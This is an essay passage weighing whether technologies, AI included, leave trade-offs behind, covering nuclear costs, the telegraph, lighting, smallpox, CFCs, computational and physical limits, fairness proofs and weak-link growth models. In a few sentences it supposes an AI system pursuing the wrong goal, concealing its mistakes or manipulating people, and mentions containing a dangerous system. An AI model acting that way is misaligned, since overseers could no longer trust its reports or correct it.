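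China's record suggests that much of the waste in nuclear construction was avoidable. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. The paper also reports that costs in China halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. Liu and He's team credit domestic suppliers, stable rules, repeated designs and cheap state loans. The loans may move some of the cost to taxpayers, and Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost figures from China are largely missing.

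Two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia started operating seven years late and cost $36.8 billion, while the builders had expected about $14 billion. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* reports that customers began paying a surcharge in 2009, long before the reactors produced any electricity. Some households had paid more than $1,000 by 2024, and a typical bill then rose by about $15 a month. According to Utility Dive, the investment bank Lazard estimated that electricity from a new American nuclear plant costs 17.5 to 25.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4 to 9.8 cents for large solar farms. But solar farms stop at night, and the MIT page quotes the nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno's view that a clean grid with 20–30% nuclear power would cost less overall than one that relied on wind and sun alone.

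### The telegraph and peace

Before the first Atlantic telegraph cable, a message took about twelve days to travel from London to Washington, Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable* estimates. In August 1858, Queen Victoria's greeting to President Buchanan took sixteen and a half hours over the cable. Scientific American's *The Atlantic Cable Laid* called the cable "a bond of peace between the nations", and the American minister Ezra Stiles Gannett said that "men who talk together daily cannot hate or disown one another". The cable failed on 1 September, less than a month after its completion, and engineers did not establish a lasting link until 1866, according to The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001).

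The lasting link brought gains in trade. Exporters no longer had to guess at foreign prices from news that was almost two weeks old, and Steinwender estimates in *Real Effects of Information Frictions* that this was worth 8% of the value of exports. But the link did not bring peace. In the last days of July 1914 the Russian tsar and the German kaiser, who were cousins, telegraphed each other repeatedly to say that they wanted to avoid war, but Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. They understood each other well enough, but they disagreed about what Austria was entitled to do to Serbia, and faster messages could not settle that disagreement.

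The telegraph's speed also created problems. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, a history of the telegraph in diplomacy, argues that when disputes moved faster, statesmen were more prone to emotional decisions and a belligerent public had more influence over them. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that slower diplomacy might have settled the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. We can't test that, and slow communication could also lead to war. In June 1812 Britain announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that most angered the United States, but Congress, which could not have heard the news, declared war two days later. The telegraph made wars by misunderstanding less likely, but it also gave governments less time to calm down. We can't tell from such cases which effect was larger.

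Gannett was more careful than his best-known line suggests. He doubted that the telegraph would make people more virtuous, and said that people often assume they will achieve a goal once they have the means.

### The price of light

Artificial light came much closer to being free. The economist William Nordhaus calculated how long people at different times had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives off in about 70 minutes. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his results as 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. To go further back, Nordhaus lit a primitive oil lamp in his dining room and measured its light. He told Kestenbaum and Goldstein of the American radio network NPR that a day's wages in ancient Babylon bought about ten minutes of light. By the 1990s, a day's wages bought about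 20,000 hours.

Before 1800, people had to choose between light and other necessities, and most spent their evenings in near darkness. Coal gas, kerosene and electricity each eased this trade-off, though slowly and unevenly. Many British households could not afford gas pipes until the 1890s, when gas companies began to install coin-operated meters, so in this case metering helped bring cheap energy to the poor. Electric light became cheaper than gas light only in the 1920s, more than 40 years after the invention of the bulb.

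Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed what people in Britain paid for light and how much they used. The table gives their figures in year-2000 pounds, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures by multiplication and division.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Use per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Spending per person | Share of average income |
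|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

During the nineteenth century the price fell by 97% and spending per person rose sevenfold. Part of the explanation is the *rebound effect*, a rise in use, caused by greater efficiency, that cancels part or all of the saving. Suppose a lamp becomes $k$ times as efficient while the price of fuel stays the same. Light then costs $1/k$ of what it did. If people respond by using $k^{\varepsilon}$ times as much light, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly use responds to price, the energy they need changes by a factor of

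$$\frac{k^{\varepsilon}}{k} = k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If $\varepsilon = 0$, people use no more light than before and get the full energy saving from a better lamp. If $\varepsilon = 1$, they save no energy, and above 1 they use more than they did with the worse lamp, which economists call backfire. Fouquet and Pearson estimate $\varepsilon$ at about 1.2 before the 1840s, 1.7 in the 1860s and between 0.5 and 0.7 for most of the twentieth century. Doubling a lamp's efficiency would thus have raised the energy used for lighting by about 60% in the 1860s. For most of the twentieth century, it would have cut energy use by between 19% and 29%, compared with 50% without any rebound.

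These estimates are rough. Incomes were also rising, and the two causes are hard to separate. Fouquet and Pearson left out some implausible results for the 1850s and 1860s, and they concede that the estimates could be artefacts of their method. An earlier study, *Seven centuries of energy services*, estimates that use per person grew 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000, while the table implies about 12,000-fold. Still, no plausible correction would reverse the overall pattern.

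Rebound is a problem for anyone trying to save energy, so it matters for data centres' electricity use. But it mostly benefits the person who buys the lamp. Victorians used the extra light to work, study and meet friends after dark. Visualizing Energy's *How did people benefit from energy transitions in the United Kingdom?* adds that such gains shrink as people grow richer, because one more lamp makes little difference in a house that is already bright.

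The remaining harm fell largely on those who had no say in the purchase. Whalers killed whales for lamp oil, and gasworks and power stations fouled the air around them. Twentieth-century whalers, with faster ships and explosive harpoons, killed nearly three million whales, many of them for margarine and soap, so Nordhaus gave kerosene too much credit when he told NPR that it "saved the whales".

### Smallpox

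The eradication of smallpox may be the clearest case of people ending a medical trade-off. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught it. In the eighteenth century, doctors could deliberately infect patients with material from a mild case to protect them, but this killed one or two in a hundred. Vaccination, which Edward Jenner introduced in 1796, eventually lowered the risk to about one death per million first vaccinations. But as long as the virus survived anywhere, every country had to keep vaccinating. In the 1960s the vaccine was still killing a few Americans each year, although the United States had seen no outbreak since 1949.

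The World Health Organization stepped up its smallpox eradication campaign in 1967, when the disease was killing roughly two million people a year. Health workers had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that used less vaccine per dose. They also learned to look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case, which took far less vaccine than vaccinating everyone. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the countries where the disease still circulated paid around two thirds of that. Routine vaccination then stopped, which removed the tiny risk the vaccine had posed to children.

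Eradicating smallpox also had drawbacks. In parts of South Asia, vaccinators broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. In 1978 the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The United States and Russia still keep samples of the virus, most people born since the 1970s have no immunity, and governments pay for emergency stocks of vaccine.

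Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, and the polio eradication campaign, which began in 1988, has cost many times as much as the smallpox one and is still unfinished.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928, the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were not flammable or poisonous. Midgley demonstrated this in public by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle. For more than 40 years, CFCs seemed to have no drawbacks.

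In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to phase them out. Richer countries set up a fund to pay for the change in poorer ones. Agreement was much easier because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes.

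Production of the controlled chemicals has since fallen by about 99%. But many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. Some of the newest refrigerants break down into an acid that persists in water. American asthma patients paid more for inhalers when the ban on CFC propellants took cheap generic versions off the market. The delay does the most harm to people who develop skin cancers and cataracts they would otherwise have avoided, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until the 2060s.

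### Whether AI would repeat the pattern

All of these technologies, including the three that succeeded, left somebody with a cost. That counts against the strong claim, at least as a forecast, and in favour of the moderate one. A British person who spends 0.2% of their income on light still faces a trade-off, but is unlikely to notice it.

Advocates of AI can reply that a lamp or a reactor could not invent a remedy for its own side effects, whereas AI might. This is partly a difference of speed, because human chemists did eventually find substitutes for CFCs. Suppose a technology does a certain amount of harm each year, each remedy takes $T$ years to arrive, and each leaves a fraction $r$ of the harm before it, including any new harm that the remedy causes. Measured in years of the original harm, the total is

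$$T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. With $r = 0.5$ and 20 years per remedy, people suffer the equivalent of 40 years of the original harm. If AI cut the wait to two years, they would suffer four. That would be an enormous improvement, though still not a technology without costs. If $r$ is 1 or more, each remedy is at least as harmful as what it replaces, and speed doesn't help.

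The reply also depends on somebody discovering the harm in time. Molina and Rowland discovered the threat CFCs posed to ozone largely by reasoning from known chemistry, so a better reasoner might well have found it sooner. But nobody predicted the Antarctic hole. The British team found it because their colleagues had been measuring ozone at the same station since the 1950s. The harm must also be reversible, or at least slow enough to catch, because even a perfect substitute for CFCs would not remove the old ones from the air.

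A remedy also helps only if the people who could apply it want to do so. Midgley's other famous invention was leaded petrol. Doctors warned in the 1920s that it would poison people, and engineers already knew other ways to stop engines from knocking, yet Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. More inventive machines would have done little to shorten that delay unless they had found an alternative so cheap that nobody bothered to defend lead.

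Unlike other technologies, an AI system may also have the side effect of pursuing the wrong goal or concealing its mistakes. If it does, people cannot trust the same system to repair itself. They need a way to check its work that does not depend on its honesty.

The historical record is a biased sample because people remember dramatic cases. If 100 of 1,000 inventions have a serious hidden drawback, and people remember half of those but only one in twenty of the rest, they will recall 50 bad cases and 45 good ones. They will conclude that about half of inventions go wrong, when the true rate is one in ten. People remember Strauss's speech selectively too. In the sentence that contains his famous phrase, he also predicted faster and safer travel, longer lives and an end to great regional famines. People rarely quote those forecasts, which have proved much more accurate.

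A fairer test would score every forecast that experts made in a given year, such as 1954. It might well show that harmful surprises are rarer than the famous failures suggest, which would support the moderate claim. It would give less support to the strong claim. Light, smallpox and CFCs are among the greatest successes, so choosing them already favours that claim, yet each still left problems behind.

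## Limits proved in physics, computation and statistics

A mathematical proof, unlike the historical record, can show whether a limit that held for people would also hold for a much better reasoner, provided the proof's assumptions apply. Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem is an example. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then use H to build a second program, D. D takes the text of a program, runs H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite of H's answer. Given its own text, D stops if H's answer is that it won't, and runs forever if H's answer is that it will. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The proof holds however intelligent H's author is.

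But the proof rules out only a program that covers every case, always answers and is never wrong. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible, and so is one that handles only simple programs. Programmers who need certainty can write in a restricted style in which every program stops. They lose some flexibility, but most everyday tasks don't need that flexibility.

### Energy

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the bit to 0 removes that entropy. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature $T$ means a heat of at least

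$$E = kT \ln 2$$

At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per erased bit.

Today's chips use far more energy than this bound requires. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip released in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and performs about $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation uses roughly $4.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules. That is about 150 million times the bound for one bit. An operation involves many bits, but even if it erases 1,000 of them, the chip uses around 150,000 times the minimum. The bound also applies to each erased bit rather than to each useful answer, so better algorithms can reach the same answer with less computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the computing needed for a given performance each year to about a third of the previous year's level. Landauer's bound therefore does not limit AI today, and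 waste heat from the world's total energy use could become a problem long before it does.

Cooling a computer does not get around Landauer's bound on Earth. At 3 degrees above absolute zero the bound is a hundred times lower, but an ideal refrigerator would need 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat back up to room temperature, so the total energy is the same. Reversible computing is more promising. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can keep a record of its intermediate steps, copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear the record without erasing any information, though this takes more time and memory. Near the bound, working faster also takes more energy. In 2012, physicists in Lyon used a microscopic bead in a laser trap to measure the heat from erasing a single bit, and it came close to Landauer's figure only when they erased the bit slowly.

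Greater speed makes one physical limit, the speed of light, more troublesome. Light takes about 57 milliseconds to travel the 17,000 kilometres from London to Sydney. People hardly notice that delay, but for an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, it would be like waiting nearly six seconds. The faster such systems think, the more they have to choose between working closely together and spreading out.

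### Prediction

Some systems are hard to predict even when they follow simple rules exactly. For example, a system might double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole part, and repeat. A small difference between two starting numbers doubles at each step until it is as large as the range of possible values. In binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the point. Someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits of the starting number therefore knows nothing about its value after 20 steps.

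Real systems stretch errors by different amounts at different moments. If the stretching factors are $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_t$, a small starting error $\varepsilon$ grows to

$$\varepsilon \times a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_t \approx \varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the long-run average of $\ln a_i$. A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds and $\lambda$ is positive. Forecasts stop being useful when the error reaches some tolerance $\delta$. Leaving out a constant that appears in the version by Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, this happens after a time

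$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

The error doubles every $\ln 2 / \lambda$ units of time. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction horizon by $\ln 1000 / \lambda$, only about ten doubling times, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A millionfold improvement adds about twenty.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers what this would mean for an AI with unlimited computing power. It argues that there would still be low limits on how well such a system could do some tasks, because it could never start from perfect measurements. Instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb what is being measured, and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Even that atomic-scale uncertainty can matter, because an error the width of an atom needs only about 33 doublings to reach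 a metre.

Their main example is the weather. They write that after about ten days, a simulation does worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. That figure reflected the forecasting systems of the time, and AI has since extended it. GenCast, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2024, beat the leading conventional system on most measures for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Forecasts therefore had room to improve within the limit on predictability, but nobody should expect a forecast of whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

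Heninger and Johnson point out that in simple chaotic systems, one can often predict the statistics of the motion even when one can't predict the motion itself. For example, a forecaster can't name next year's rainy days but can estimate how many there will be. A superintelligence might well find statistical patterns that people have missed. But in more complicated systems, the statistics may shift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

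They suspect that some important human behaviour is unpredictable in this way, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If so, even a superintelligence would find it hard to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. They admit that nobody knows whether chaos in neurons affects the behaviour of a whole brain, and the argument is much weaker for brains than for the weather. A manipulator also doesn't need to foresee every reply, because it can watch how the person responds and adjust.

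The same is true of chaotic systems generally, and this is the most important gap in the argument from chaos. The formula applies to a forecaster who measures once and then waits. Someone who measures again each time the error doubles needs only about one new bit of information per measurement to keep the error from growing. If they can also push the system, its sensitivity helps, because small pushes have large effects. Steering requires access, however. Engineers can nudge a laser thousands of times a second, but nobody can yet do the same to the atmosphere. Amodei listed chaos among the factors that intelligence cannot get around. He was right about long-range prediction, but people often want a particular outcome more than a forecast.

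### Hard problems

Exponential growth also limits computation. 3-SAT is the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy many conditions, each involving three of the variables. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible settings. A machine that checks $10^{18}$ settings a second would need about a second to try them all for 60 variables, but some 40,000 years for 100. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more variables in the same time, just as a thousandfold better measurement adds only ten more doubling times.

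A better method can do more than a faster machine. The best methods before 2026 took roughly $1.307^n$ steps, which is still exponential growth, but with the same budget of $10^{18}$ steps they could guarantee an answer for about 155 variables instead of 60. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

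Some people infer that such problems would limit any AI. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that theorems about hardness hold however smart the solver is, and expresses the hope that engineers could use hard problems to contain a dangerous system. But nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack quick methods. That is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons to believe it: many people have looked for a quick method without finding one, and a quick method for any one NP-hard problem would yield quick methods for every problem in NP.

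Failure to find a method was also part of the case for a stronger conjecture, which has now turned out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every method for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated disproof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method takes about

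$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where $O$ hides a constant factor. The exponent still grows, but slightly more slowly than $n$. The method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm does not help anyone solve 3-SAT in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that it would overtake older methods at about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, and improves the method to lower that point to $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. The paper also proves that a broad class of methods of this kind cannot gain anything for general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. Most theorems that rested on the old exponential time hypothesis (ETH) need little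 repair. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rederives many of them from a weaker conjecture dating from 1990, with only a tiny loss in the exponent.

AI has also strengthened the case that some problems are inherently hard to compute. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Quick methods exist for the determinant, but the proofs rule out equally compact ones for the permanent. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the failure of the exponential time hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the new proofs had raised it to 96%.

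The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that P ≠ NP, even if true, would matter less than Pebblebed suggests. The conjecture concerns methods that solve every case exactly, including the worst, as the problem grows without limit. People seldom need all of that. Researchers have found provably shortest tours for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Programs that solve 3-SAT are used routinely in computer security. People can also sometimes change the task, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor eyesight can manage.

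Genewein and colleagues agree that these limits are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. This seems right for delivery routes, where a tour that is 0.05% too long makes almost no practical difference. But approximation can be hard too. If each condition in a 3-SAT problem involves three different variables, setting the variables by coin flips satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no quick method can guarantee a larger share, even when some setting satisfies them all. And for some purposes an approximate answer is useless, as when a password has one wrong letter.

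Gwern's argument also covers encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency often obtained messages without solving the hard problem that protected them, for instance by intercepting computers in the post or stealing keys. This supports Gwern's view that hardness theorems are little help in predicting who wins in practice. It doesn't support the optimists, though, because the agency gained at the expense of the messages' owners.

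Another argument from complexity concerns AI that designs better AI. The writer Ramez Naam reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could design only a mind $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as intelligent as those designers. That is about 70% of the machine's own level, so progress would peter out. Gwern replies that Naam holds resources fixed, while a capable system could obtain more computers. He adds that small advantages can compound and have large consequences. A chess player who is slightly better than every rival wins far more than a slightly larger share of the tournaments. Such competitive gains mostly come at somebody else's expense, but they show that slow progress on hard problems does not necessarily mean small effects on the world.

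### Matrix multiplication

In 2026 AI both pushed back a limit and proved where it lies. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is among the most common operations in computing, including in AI systems. The schoolbook method for two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications of single numbers, or eight when $n$ is 2. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that nobody could multiply two $2 \times 2$ matrices with fewer than eight, but found a way to do it with seven.

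The saving of one multiplication in eight compounds for large matrices. One can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a $2 \times 2$ matrix, and do the same inside each block. Each halving of the size then replaces one multiplication with seven smaller ones instead of eight, so the total work grows as $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of $n$ that any method can reach, up to an arbitrarily small margin. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, and by 2026 they had lowered the known upper bound to 2.371177, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) recounts.

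In late September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of an upper bound below 2.258 on the exponent of matrix multiplication, followed on 2 October by a proof of a bound of 9/4, or 2.25. The October proof showed that methods with this exponent exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* then gave an explicit construction. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

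Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines how that proof works. If a method beat 9/4 by some fixed margin, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method exists. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the number of multiplications must be at least a few times $n^2$, which allowed an exponent of 2.

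The table gives the number of multiplications for $n$ = 10,000 at each exponent, with constant factors left out.

| Exponent | Status | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Schoolbook method | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | Best bound before September 2026 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | Exact value | 1 billion |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 100 million |

Practical speed depends on the constant factors. If a new method took $1{,}000 \times n^{2.25}$ multiplications, it would overtake the schoolbook method only at $n$ = 10,000. If the factor were a million, it would overtake only at $n$ = 100 million, when each matrix would have $10^{16}$ entries. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". The exponent also leaves out accumulated rounding errors and the time a chip spends moving numbers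 in and out of memory. Maier therefore expects no change to practical computing.

The lower bound covers exact methods that work for all matrices and use only arithmetic on the entries. Other kinds of improvement remain possible, since many real matrices consist mostly of zeros and many users would accept an approximate product. Within its assumptions, the theorem applies to every future AI as much as to people. It also shows that forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Experts who had watched progress stall near 2.37 could reasonably have concluded that no further improvement was possible, and those who expected 2 were too hopeful.

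### Fairness

Proofs can also show that several desirable things are incompatible. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan considered scores that estimate the probability of some outcome, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They set out three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- Among people with a score of 80%, about 80% reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
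- People who will not reoffend get the same average score in every group.
- People who will reoffend get the same average score in every group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The core of the proof is short. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $x$ the average score of those who won't, and $y$ the average score of those who will. The first condition makes the group's average score equal to $p$, so

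$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad (1-p)x = p(1-y)$$

The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Everyone who won't reoffend then gets a score of 0%, and everyone who will gets 100%.

Some invented numbers show what happens as prediction improves. Suppose 50% of group A and 32% of group B will reoffend. A weak test gives each person a score of either 80% or 20%, and a strong test gives either 95% or 5%. Both tests meet the first condition exactly.

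| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test: share of non-reoffenders with the high score | 20% | 6% |
| Weak test: share of reoffenders with the low score | 20% | 50% |
| Strong test: share of non-reoffenders with the high score | 5% | 2% |
| Strong test: share of reoffenders with the low score | 5% | 11% |

With the weak test, harmless people in group A are more than three times as likely to get the high score as harmless people in group B. A similar dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts used. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. The strong test narrows the gap from 14 percentage points to 3. The conflict remains but affects far fewer people,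 as expected under the moderate claim.

It is uncertain how close any system could come to perfect prediction, but for human lives the evidence so far is discouraging. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about children and their families to predict how the children and their households would be doing when the children were 15. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and about 5% in several other outcomes, hardly better than a simple model with four variables. Today's AI might do better, and richer data would surely help. But whether someone reoffends may depend on a job offer or a quarrel that hasn't happened yet. Courts also usually know only who was arrested again, so a perfect forecast of their records would still be wrong about people who were arrested by mistake or never caught.

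Even without perfect prediction, the three conditions would become compatible if the two groups' crime rates converged, which would happen if fewer people in group A had reason to commit crimes. A court can also reduce the harm its mistakes do. In New York City, text messages reminding people of their court dates cut missed appearances by about a fifth. Sending a reminder to someone who would have come anyway does them almost no harm, so it matters much less if one group gets more unnecessary reminders than the other.

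## Growth models in which the slowest task holds back output

The proofs above concern single tasks, but making almost anything takes many. AI may become excellent at some of them long before it can do the rest. In economists' weak-link models, the tasks it could not do would then hold back total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that Michael Kremer named his 1993 version after the O-ring, the rubber seal that turned brittle in record cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's other parts could not make up for the leaking seal.

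A journey works in a similar way. Suppose a traveller covers 100 kilometres by train in one hour and then 100 kilometres of mountain road in four. An infinitely fast train would cut the trip from five hours to four, raising the average speed by 25%, and any further time saving would require a better road.

### The production function

For an economy with $n$ tasks, the usual formula is

$$Y = \left(\alpha_1 Y_1^{\rho} + \alpha_2 Y_2^{\rho} + \dots + \alpha_n Y_n^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

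$Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done, and $\alpha_i$ is the task's importance. The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the price of one task rises 1% relative to the others, people use about $\sigma$% less of it relative to the others. At $\sigma = 0$, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, so more of one cannot make up for less of another.

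When $\sigma$ is below one, $\rho$ is negative and every task is essential. If some $Y_i$ falls to zero, its term becomes infinite and total output is zero. If some $Y_i$ becomes infinite, its term vanishes and total output stays finite. At $\sigma = 1/2$ the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\alpha_1}{Y_1} + \frac{\alpha_2}{Y_2} + \dots + \frac{\alpha_n}{Y_n}$$

which is the rule for the average speed of a journey, where $Y_i$ is the speed on each leg and $\alpha_i$ the leg's share of the distance.

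Now let one task become free and unlimited while the amount of every other task stays the same. In a competitive market, a task's share of spending, $s$, equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Removing its term therefore leaves $1-s$ of the sum, and output changes by a factor of

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

At $\sigma = 1/2$ the exponent is 1, so output is multiplied by $1/(1-s)$. The train took a fifth of the travelling time, so $s = 0.2$ and the multiplier is 1.25. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would add about 2% to output. To double output, a task that accounts for half of all spending would have to become free.

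| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Gain if $s$ = 2% | Gain if $s$ = 33% | Gain if $s$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

A lot therefore depends on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Economists have often estimated the elasticity between capital and labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review that puts this elasticity at about 0.3 and two other studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. The paper shows that these figures are upper bounds on $\sigma$ in its model, and sets $\sigma$ to 0.3.

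They also cite business spending on computing. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it. That share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%.

This is good evidence that computing has been a complement to other work, but not that $\sigma$ is constant. For instance, the price elasticity of British demand for light fell from above one to below one as light became plentiful. AI services may still be at the early stage, where the elasticity is above one. If so, the formula would understate what people gain as these services become cheaper.

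### Returns that level off

The same function shows how marginal returns to intelligence can shrink. In a 2025 Brookings Institution paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector and treat them as complements. In their model, the returns to more AI saturate however fast it scales, because physical capacity grows much more slowly.

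Suppose intellectual tasks account for a third of spending and $\sigma$ is one half. Doubling intellectual work then raises output by 20%, a tenfold increase raises it by 43%, a hundredfold increase by 49%, and an unlimited increase by 50%. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase.

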